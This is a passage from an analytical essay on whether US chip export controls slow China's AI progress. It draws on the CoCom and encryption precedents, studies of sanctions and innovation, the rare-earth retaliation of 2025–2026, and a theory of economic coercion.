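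Parekh reports that Washington and American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block copying, smuggling and renting at once. If the gap grows over the next year, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible. None can explain much of the widening Parekh describes, because the measures took effect after laboratories had trained the models he compared.

Legal access to chips also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. Chinese laboratories have trained models on chips they bought before the controls, weaker chips that the rules allowed, and machines they rented abroad. A strong model trained this way may be evidence that the rules had gaps, rather than that compute doesn't matter. Stanciuc connects Moonshot's Kimi K3 with legal rentals, but Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes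 the documents. Without knowing which chips Moonshot used to train the model, nobody can say whether it succeeded despite the controls or by getting round them.

Four years of chip controls have not opened a gap of several years. The gap may have grown a little since 2025, as supporters of denial predicted, but estimates of it differ by at least that much. Without the controls, China might be slightly or much closer. The DeepSeek delay and the high price of smuggled servers suggest that more Nvidia chips would have helped.

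### Chips compared with software

The success of past attempts to deny technology to rivals has depended heavily on how easy the technology was to copy. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), but some restricted goods still got through. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Even so, the Soviet Union had to find a willing seller and get each machine across the border, because owning one did not make it easy to produce more.

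CoCom's members also agreed on what to restrict, an advantage that the recent American controls often lacked. CoCom closed in 1994, and the 42 members of the voluntary arrangement that replaced it, including Russia, have struggled to reach agreement. The United States therefore acted alone in October 2022, and European and Japanese companies sold China more equipment. The United States did much better at restricting ASML's most advanced machines, because it needed the cooperation of only one government.

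Encryption software was far harder to control. For much of the 1990s, the United States generally allowed companies to export it only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found a key in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to want stronger encryption.

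Strong encryption was already available abroad. PGP, a free American encryption program, had spread overseas through the internet soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer. American companies complained that the controls were losing them sales to foreign competitors without keeping anything secret. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of the export restrictions.

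There is good reason to expect controls on chips to last longer than the controls on encryption did. One leaked copy of the encryption program PGP was enough to supply the whole world, but a smuggler who wants to supply 95,000 chips has to move all of them. Training methods and open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are more like PGP, because they can be copied.

Renting can also weaken controls on chips, because a company in Beijing can send work over the internet to a server in Malaysia and download the finished model. Closing the data centre afterwards would stop the company from training another model there, but the company would keep the one it had downloaded.

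## Does denial speed up a rival's own industry?

A chip ban also protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. Castro blames American controls for much of Huawei's rise, whereas Feith thinks China would have built its own chip industry anyway. Deciding between them requires an estimate of what Chinese firms would have done without the controls. Nobody can observe that for AI chips, but an earlier American rule happened to create a good comparison group.

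### The rule of 2007

In July 2006 the Commerce Department proposed to restrict sales to China of 77 groups of products with both civilian and military uses. After public objections, officials reviewed each product's military value, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They cut the list to 59 groups in the final rule of June 2007. An exporter needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that its product would have a military use in China. Small exporters often couldn't tell which customers had ties to the Chinese armed forces, so many avoided risky sales.

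*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed about 10,000 Chinese firms until 2013. It compared those that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent in value. Their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so suppliers elsewhere didn't make up for the loss.

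The affected firms also did more research. Liu and colleagues then looked at Chinese companies that made the controlled kinds of product and sold to these firms:

| Change relative to comparison group | Firms that had imported controlled products | Their Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% | No significant change |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | No significant change |
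| Patents related to controlled products | +65.1% | +361% |
| Other patents | +41.6% | No significant change |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Weak evidence of a rise |

The percentage increases in patents are large partly because the firms had few to begin with. A typical importer had applied for about one patent every four years, so 41.3 per cent more means one extra application a year for every ten firms. The suppliers went from about 0.02 related patents each per year to 0.09, or one extra a year for every 14 suppliers.

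The importers also patented more in unrelated fields, so they weren't just trying to copy the products they had lost. Copying foreign inventions doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because Chinese law bars patents on technology that is already public, and the number of patents eventually granted also rose.

The estimate for research spending is the least reliable. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with one that had resembled it before 2007, they still found a rise in patents, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

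The result for suppliers has a different weakness. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014. They therefore counted companies that had learned to make a controlled product after 2007 and won customers by 2014, but missed those that had tried and failed. The comparison group has the same flaw, but the bias was probably stronger for products that firms could no longer import, so the true effect on suppliers may be smaller than 361 per cent.

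However, the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether the patents led to better products or higher productivity. Their study is good evidence that denial can prompt firms to search for alternatives, but weaker evidence that the search succeeds.

### Why listed firms patented less

World Bank research found, by contrast, that Chinese firms patented less after the US Commerce Department put them on its Entity List. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. The listed firms went on to file 9.9 per cent fewer patents. The fall was 14.0 per cent when patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them, so the quality of the firms' inventions fell too.

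The two policies did different kinds of damage. The 2007 rule cut thousands of firms off from particular inputs, but they kept almost all of their sales. A listing cuts a firm off from far more American technology. Albertson and colleagues found that listings reduced revenue by 58 per cent on average, which leaves firms much less to spend on research. Some of the lost business may go to unlisted competitors, whose extra research would not appear in a study of listed firms.

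Cao and colleagues looked for such gains elsewhere in China, with mixed results. Unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields also patented a little less. But firms patented slightly more in upstream fields, which produce the technology that the restricted fields build on. This increase fits the finding about suppliers in 2007.

Losing research partners seems to matter even more than losing revenue. The entire fall in patents came from listed firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Listed firms without American co-inventors filed more patents than before, partly because some filed in years when they would otherwise have filed none. The 2007 rule named products instead of companies, so Chinese engineers could presumably keep working with American colleagues.

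This is probably the best explanation for the clash, because it nearly reconciles the two studies. A firm may invent more if it loses only its imports, but less if it also loses the people it invents with. The explanation also suggests that the damage will be harder to repeat. Between 2002 and 2012, American inventors contributed to about 6 per cent of Chinese patents granted in China and a third of those granted through the main foreign and international routes, but their relative importance has declined since.

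The studies also cover different periods. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the 2007 rule, but the World Bank's patent data run only to 2021, and many of the listings came in 2018 or later. Cao and colleagues accept that the long-run effect may differ. The different periods can't fully explain the conflicting results, though, because patenting rose soon after the 2007 rule.

China was also going through a patent boom when the 2007 rule took effect. Makers of computers and telecoms equipment were especially keen to file patents for strategic reasons between 2007 and 2011, according to research cited in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). Electrical machinery was one of the largest categories under the rule, so the boom could have raised patenting more among affected firms than in the comparison group. This is less of a worry because Liu and colleagues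 took account of industry when they matched firms and still found that patenting rose.

Patents are an awkward measure because they may appear years after the research, and because a firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file abroad. Hayakawa and Yang therefore prefer to measure research spending, which a firm can change quickly. Using data from 2015 to 2022, they found no significant change in research spending at listed firms, although the firms' total assets fell. The firms that faced the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies, so Beijing may have made up part of the loss.

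This result helps explain why some earlier studies, which divided research spending by total assets, concluded that listing encourages research. If a firm keeps spending 5 units on research while its assets shrink from 100 to 80, the ratio rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the United States listed it, though the company is often cited as one that responded to American pressure by investing more. Spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022. On Hayakawa and Yang's figures, that is growth of about 12 per cent a year, down from 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Growth might have slowed anyway as Huawei got bigger, or slowed much more without the pressure to replace American technology, so the rise doesn't show that the listing made Huawei spend more.

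### When China withheld rare earths

China, which mined 98 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2009, has similarly restricted exports to other countries. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and in September, during a dispute over a fishing boat, it reportedly halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

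Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, scored each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much rare earth it needed, directly or through its suppliers, and by how hard each metal was to replace. They counted patents for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. Exposed industries in China, which still had plenty of rare earths, showed no clear increase.

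One of the patents came from Daesung Electric, a South Korean company that redesigned a position sensor so that it no longer needed a rare-earth magnet. In its application, the company gave the recent price rise as the reason. Higher prices make such inventions more valuable. If a motor contains $2 worth of rare earths, halving the amount saves $1 per motor. After a 20-fold price rise, the same invention saves $20.

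Exports from the exposed industries outside China also grew faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure, or about 3 per cent over eight years. In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, this kind of innovation removes almost all of the harm that the restrictions would otherwise have done to other countries. The size of that effect depends on assumptions about how easily firms can redirect research towards a scarce input, but the patent and export data support its direction.

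China's customers found it much easier to use less rare earth material than to replace China as their supplier. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened but soon shut again when its owner went bankrupt, and new production in Australia fell short of plans. China still dominates refining. The surge in patents also faded after China lifted its restrictions in 2015. This gives some support to Castro's view that renewed American sales could weaken China's effort to replace American chips, but Beijing can now keep up the pressure to replace them by limiting imports itself.

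Chinese AI developers may have responded to the chip controls in the same way, by learning to manage with less computing power. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, adapting them with little computation and running them on small devices. Developers also made more copies of public software projects related to language models around major American policy announcements, and the increase was about twelve times as large for projects linked to China as for American ones.

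Jin and colleagues call this an association, and it may have causes other than the controls. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the October 2022 controls and drew developers everywhere to language models. OpenAI didn't offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to work with open models. Beijing had also been promoting open and collaborative innovation since 2015. The shift towards saving compute is easier to connect with the controls than the shift towards openness, since a developer short of chips has an obvious reason to use less compute.

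### What was already planned

Feith is right that China's ambition came before the chip controls, as the 2014 chip fund suggests. Cambricon and CXMT were in business by 2016, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put the company on the Entity List.

Chinese equipment makers also needed customers, but before 2022 Chinese factories were reluctant to buy their machines. CSIS reports that domestic firms supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of China's chip-making equipment before the controls, despite years of state support. Their share reached 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, ahead of the government's target of 30 per cent. For machines that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it, the share is now 40 per cent.

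The rise of Chinese toolmakers is the best evidence that the controls sped up China's industry. Foreign suppliers were also selling China more equipment during much of this period, so the rise didn't come from a collapse in imports. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales would have grown faster if Chinese factories had not been redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines.

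The evidence is still weaker than that of the 2007 study, because there is no comparison group of similar machines that Washington nearly restricted but didn't. China also set up its largest chip fund in 2024, and officials told companies to buy Chinese products. These measures might have raised the share even without export controls. But subsidies and official pressure had achieved little before 2022, so the fear of losing foreign suppliers probably helped change buyers' minds.

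Most of the gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chip, which matter little for AI. The hardest machine to replace is ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. CSIS cites reports that a team including former ASML engineers has built a prototype of one in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from parts of older ASML machines. It may still be years away from reliable production, but a few years ago many people would have thought even a prototype unlikely.

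### Chips, wafers and memory

Huawei is in the position of both groups in the studies. The controls keep other Chinese companies from freely importing AI chips, so Huawei gains customers for its own, as the suppliers did in 2007. But Huawei is also on the Entity List and can't buy the best tools, memory or manufacturing services, which limits how many chips it can make.

Demand has certainly arrived. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, gives a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of how China's market for AI servers is changing:

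| Source of chips | Share in 2025 | Forecast share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies such as Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves | 20% | 23% |

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. Competition among Chinese firms is also growing. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, which it compares with Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips.

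Huawei's prices are a better guide to China's chip supply than the Chinese share of the market, which can grow even if China has no more chips. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In most industries a price rise like that would quickly lead to new factories, but the equipment controls slow that response in China.

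SMIC makes Huawei's processors. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, growing by a third each year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. But Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and has to compete with Huawei and the smartphone business for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

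SMIC also gets less out of each wafer. It uses a 7-nanometre process, while TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 4 nanometres, roughly two generations ahead, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, a larger share of SMIC's chips are faulty, and it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, which is as much as Nvidia took in every nine or ten days in its latest quarter.

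Memory is an even tighter limit. Huawei was cut off from the latest foreign high-bandwidth memory and designed its own for the Ascend 950. It has not named the manufacturer (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). CXMT has begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. That came roughly two years after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

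CXMT is making progress on high-bandwidth memory, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E was usable in October 2026, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). A company with easy access to Korean memory would have little reason to buy from a factory that throws away at least seven chips in ten. If denial makes Korean memory scarce, the company may have no choice but to buy from CXMT, which gives CXMT the practice it needs to improve. But in late November, Downing still found no Chinese company making high-bandwidth memory in volume.

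Huawei's current output also depends heavily on foreign suppliers. It has used stockpiled TSMC processors and foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028, compared with slightly under 4 per cent in 2026. Much of what looks like Chinese substitution therefore results from gaps in the controls. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to meet Huawei's needs by around 2030. After that, Huawei's main problem would be that each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's.

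DeepSeek is partly replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It will use them to run its models but still trains mostly on Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times.

Huawei has brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The company says each generation will have twice the computing power of the one before, with the Ascend 970 due in 2028. If leading laboratories start to train their best models on the 960 in 2027, that would be much stronger evidence of substitution than a rise in Huawei's market share.

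### How long it takes to overtake

Suppose denial does speed up China's industry. Its chipmakers still have to make up for the lost imports before China is better off, and a simple example shows how long that could take. China starts with 80 units of imported chips a year and 20 of its own, and both would grow by 30 per cent a year. Denial cuts imports to 20, after which they grow at the same rate as before, and it raises the growth of domestic supply to 60 per cent:

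| Year | Supply without denial | Supply with denial | Total so far without denial | Total so far with denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 220 | 126 | 619 | 309 |
| 7 | 483 | 432 | 1,758 | 1,213 |
| 8 | 627 | 662 | 2,386 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 1,060 | 1,586 | 4,262 | 4,484 |

Denial costs China 60 units of imports at the start, and it would have had 20 units of domestic supply anyway. Its industry therefore has to catch up with 80 units that are themselves growing by 30 per cent a year. If *t* is the number of years since the ban, the two paths cross when

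20 × 1.6ᵗ = 80 × 1.3ᵗ, so *t* = ln 4 / ln (1.6/1.3), or about 6.7 years.

China's annual supply is higher with denial from then on, but its total supply since the ban doesn't catch up until the tenth year. At the worst point, after seven years, it has received 31 per cent fewer chips than it would have without the ban. If every chip wears out after five years, the number in use catches up in the ninth year.

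The result depends heavily on how much denial speeds up domestic growth. At 45 per cent a year instead of 60, the first crossing takes 12.7 years. If domestic supply grew by only a third a year, like SMIC's advanced capacity, it would take about 55 years. Wafer capacity is a pessimistic guide to chip supply, because a chipmaker can also improve its designs and waste fewer chips. Huawei reportedly planned to double output of its best Ascend chip in 2026. If all domestic supply doubled every year, China would be ahead in just over three years, but an industry short of memory and chipmaking machines is unlikely to keep that up.

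The example treats a Chinese chip as equal to an imported one of the same rated power. Chinese chips are still harder to train models on, so the real delay would be longer for training than for running models. Imports might also have grown much faster than 30 per cent, given how quickly the rest of the world is adding compute, which would leave Chinese chipmakers with an even larger shortfall to make up.

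A government that starts denial and then abandons it may get the worst result. If Washington lifted the ban in the example at the start of the fifth year, and imports returned to their old path, China would have 228 units from imports and 131 from its own industry that year, a total 26 per cent higher than if there had never been a ban. The reversals over the H20 and H200 carried this risk, although Beijing reduced it by keeping most of the H200s out.

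Supporters of denial can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s if they expect the most important advances in AI to come before then. But anyone who expects the competition to last for decades would consider seven years of chip scarcity in China too small a benefit if China then no longer needed American chips.

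## Which side loses more when supplies are cut in both directions?

While China works on its own chips, it can also withhold supplies that the United States needs. If all trade between the two countries stopped, China would probably lose more. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, estimate that China would lose 1.37 per cent of its economic activity and the United States 0.56 per cent.

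The model uses 2022 data on 80 economies and 50 industries. It assumes that firms can't replace 30 per cent of the trade they lose and that prices have no time to adjust. About three-fifths of China's loss comes from losing customers, above all American households, whereas most of the American loss comes from missing inputs. Changing the assumptions changes the size of the losses but rarely which country in a pair loses more.

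Governments rarely stop all trade, though. They restrict the inputs a rival needs most. A model with 50 broad industries can't show how much a factory depends on one rare earth. A country that would lose more from a complete break may still do better when both sides restrict only a few materials.

### What decides the damage

Suppose a factory uses $500 worth of gallium a day to make $1 million worth of chips, and can't make them without it. Its only supplier cuts it off when it has two months' supply left, and a new supplier would need five months to start deliveries. The factory would lose three months of production, worth about $90 million, because it lacked $45,000 worth of gallium. Doubling the stockpile would reduce the loss to one month. With the original stockpile, the loss would be half a month if a second supplier already provided half of the factory's gallium and continued to do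 so.

Over a few years, buyers can redesign their products or find other sources, so stockpiles matter less and the sender's share of supply matters more. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, express this in a formula. If a country supplies a share *s* of another's imports of some input and then withholds it, the average price of those imports rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), raised to the power 1/(*σ* − 1). The number *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general, and 2 would describe something much harder to replace:

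| Share withheld | Price factor if switching is easy (*σ* = 6) | Price factor if switching is hard (*σ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 100 |

China had 91 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining capacity in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). If China supplied that share of a country's refined rare-earth imports and buyers found it hard to switch, withholding those supplies would multiply the price by about 11.

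The United States has similar control over the best AI chips, but withholding them does damage more slowly, because chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working, whereas a factory uses up some of its gallium every day.

### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

The contest over minerals and chips had already begun in December 2024, when China retaliated a day after new American chip controls. It then escalated quickly:

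| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making machines | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and requires a licence for the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and blacklists American firms |
| May–July 2025 | Stops sales of chip-design software, then allows them again along with the H20 | Approves rare-earth licences slowly, then agrees to speed up |
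| September–October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to firms that listed companies own | Adds five rare earths and covers foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |
| November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends the October rules and the ban on the three metals |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension and restricts foreign data centres | Extends its suspensions |

The events of mid-2025 suggest that the rare-earth licences put pressure on Washington. American officials complained that China was approving too few of them, and halted the software sales partly in response. They allowed those sales again after China promised faster approvals. Lutnick also linked the decision to allow H20 sales again to the dispute over magnets.

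In October 2025 Trump answered China's new rules by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, and both sides suspended their newest measures for a year. Each kept its older, more important controls. China still required licences for the seven rare earths, and the United States still restricted AI chips and chip-making machines, although it allowed H200 sales that December.

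When the year was nearly over, both governments extended their suspensions by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027, and China extended the suspension of its October rules to the same date. China also continued to suspend a ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and a ban on 11 other American firms trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Because the dates match, either side can retaliate at once if the other lets its suspension lapse.

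Few people expected much from the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. Ryan Hass, a former adviser to President Obama, thought China wanted to "prolong this fragile stability", according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the summit produced no new agreement on rare earths.

China had a good opportunity to retaliate that month, because its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end eight days after the American rule on foreign data centres took effect. Beijing extended the suspension instead, which The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes as an effort to avoid escalation. China may have been saving the threat for the January negotiations, or it may have decided that the rule was not worth a trade war.

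### What ran short

The April 2025 licences reduced supplies within weeks. In May, China exported about three-quarters fewer rare-earth magnets by weight than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. Carmakers stopped production first because each car contains dozens of small motors and carmakers keep few spare parts.

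The shortages also affected materials for chips and data centres:

| Material | Use | Price outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Optical fibre | About $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023, almost $5,000 in September 2025 |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings in chip-etching machines and on gas-turbine blades | About $6 a kilogram in January 2025, $270 in November |
| Dysprosium | Heat-resistant magnets in motors and factory robots | Roughly tripled in Europe in the month after the April controls |

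Yttrium still cost about $7 a kilogram in China in November 2025, a small fraction of what manufacturers elsewhere paid. The shortage outside China could delay American data centres even if it didn't affect chips, because developers already wait years for gas turbines, which have protective coatings that contain yttrium.

China's October rules would have affected more of the supply chain. They added five rare earths, including erbium, which amplifies light signals in long fibre links. They covered lithium batteries, which data centres use for backup power. According to AsiaOne, the rules also covered some industrial diamonds, which chipmakers use to slice and polish wafers.

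Some of the banned metals reached the United States anyway. In the five months after December 2024, the country imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined, although neither mines much antimony. Traders were apparently sending Chinese metal through third countries, much as smugglers send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

In October 2025, a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, showed how much damage the loss of a cheap part can do. Nexperia's Chinese owner was on the American Entity List. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. Many of these chips cost only a few cents, but without them Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico.

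### What the sender pays

A government that bans exports also hurts its own exporters. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on the Entity List or two similar lists. It compares them with others of similar size in the same industry.

When the government listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5 per cent relative to its expected level. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and total losses were $130 billion. This one-off fall reflected what investors expected the controls to cost over many years. Revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks tightened their lending.

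The suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries over the next three years. They also dropped some unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared these firms would pass the goods on. Meanwhile, the listed companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, found no evidence of harm. It identified the companies affected by the controls from their statements to investors, then compared both groups' research spending in the two years before and after. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 per cent. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised it by 68 per cent and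 the others by 27 per cent.

The controls almost certainly didn't cause the faster growth. They applied to the chips and machines that AI data centres need, so they mostly affected companies that were about to benefit from the AI boom. CSIS also points to government subsidies and the leading firms' large profits.

Both findings can be true, because a company can lose revenue to export controls and still spend more on research. Suppose a chipmaker has sales of 100, including 20 in China, and spends a fifth of its revenue on research. Demand then doubles everywhere. If the chipmaker can still sell to China, its sales rise to 200 and it spends 40 on research. If the controls end its Chinese sales, its sales rise to 160 and it spends 32. Its research spending has then risen by 60 per cent, but is still 20 per cent lower than it would have been with access to China.

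The studies also measured different things. Crosignani and colleagues looked at many industries and found no significant fall in capital spending, which is consistent with firms cutting jobs before long-term investment. The CSIS study covered only chip companies during a boom, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI demand fell.

A complete break would cost more. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for ITIF, estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion of this, mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion, and firms in Europe, Taiwan and Japan most of the rest. The loss is large, but Nvidia alone now takes in that much revenue every two months.

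China gives up far less money when it restricts rare earths. Its exports of these metals and the magnets made from them are worth only a few billion dollars a year, yet factories abroad need them to make goods worth vastly more. The United States therefore probably has more to lose in a short contest over AI supplies. In a longer one, US chip controls keep reducing the compute China can add, while China's customers have time to find other sources of minerals.

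### How threats drive customers away

Clayton and colleagues explain why a chokepoint can lose its power when a government uses it. They begin with a supplier that everyone uses because it is large and efficient. Other suppliers stay small, so they are expensive or offer a worse product. The government that controls the main supplier can threaten to cut off its customers, who will accept any demand that hurts them less than losing access would. The government's power is the difference between how well the customers do with the supplier and how well they do without it.

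Customers who expect such threats can reduce that difference by paying for an alternative. Suppose a second source of magnets costs a country $2 billion a year more than buying everything from China, and a cut-off would cost it $50 billion. The second source is worth having if the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 4 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent will not pay for it, but may change its mind after seeing China cut off another country.

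The country doesn't have to replace everything it buys. If switching is hard, reducing the main supplier's share from 90 to 80 per cent halves the price rise the formula gives. Clayton and colleagues conclude that governments could gain much of the security they want by finding second suppliers for a few inputs, without changing most of their trade.

In their simplest model, though, each country cuts itself off from the dominant supplier completely, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had used threats. The dominant country would do better to credibly limit its use of threats. More customers would then stay with its supplier, and the country would keep more of its power.

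The theory also suggests that a dominant country may subsidise its exports, because cheap goods stop foreign competitors from growing. That makes it harder to insure against China, since a new mine can go bankrupt if Chinese prices fall. In July 2025, three months after China introduced its rare-earth licences, the Pentagon guaranteed a minimum price for ten years to MP Materials, which owns California's Mountain Pass mine. The guaranteed price was nearly twice the market price at the time, and the difference is in effect an insurance premium.

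The model includes only one country that can make threats, so it fits the United States and China, which can threaten each other, less well than it fits a smaller country that depends on American chips.

### Galileo and the controls of 2026

Europe insured itself against the United States in this way by building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. The American military controls GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. European governments worried about depending on a system that a foreign military could degrade or switch off, and they approved Galileo in 2002 despite American objections. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, after Europe had spent about €10 billion.

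The United States had tried restraint. President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the GPS signal two years before Europe approved Galileo, and in 2007 Washington said it would buy new satellites that couldn't introduce them. Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway, perhaps because a later president could still have blocked the signal in other ways. This suggests that the restraint Clayton and colleagues recommend is hard to promise credibly. GPS kept its users, and most phones now use both systems, but the United States can no longer leave Europe without satellite navigation.

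The American controls of 2026 gave other countries a stronger reason to insure themselves against being cut off. Europe built Galileo to guard against a possible cutoff, whereas the June letter to Anthropic actually cut off allied businesses and governments. Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries can't afford to train their own frontier models, because the cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend running models on domestic machines, using open-weight models as a fallback and sharing computing centres with neighbouring countries.

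These are recommendations, and governments have had only six months to act on them. Some spending that looks like a reaction began earlier. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025, 16 months before the letter. If Europe fills those centres with Nvidia's chips, it will be better protected against losing access to American models, but not against a ban on chips.

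Open-weight models are much quicker to adopt than Galileo was, because a government can download one today. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on them is politically riskier than people assume. Chinese companies now lead in such models, so Washington could press a country that relied on them to stop.

Southeast Asian countries have fewer options. The licence requirement of November 2026 applies to a Malaysian data-centre company but may not apply to an American one nearby, so the Malaysian company has good reason to look for another supplier. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it has put its foreign sales on hold.

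Malaysia's earlier behaviour fits the theory. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, a sensible concession for a country that could not replace them. It also has good reason not to side fully with Washington. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate that a complete break in trade with China would reduce economic activity by almost 6 per cent in Malaysia and Singapore and about 5 per cent in Thailand.

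If the theory is right, data centres in these countries will start ordering Chinese chips once Huawei can spare them, even if Nvidia's are better. They may do so sooner if Congress requires tracking on exported chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a state that controls a central point in a network can use it to gather information as well as to deny access.

### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

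A conflict that has nothing to do with AI can also disrupt chip supplies. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. Qatar extracts helium from natural gas and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. In 2026 the war with Iran closed the strait and damaged Qatar's plants, cutting off about a third of the world's helium supply.

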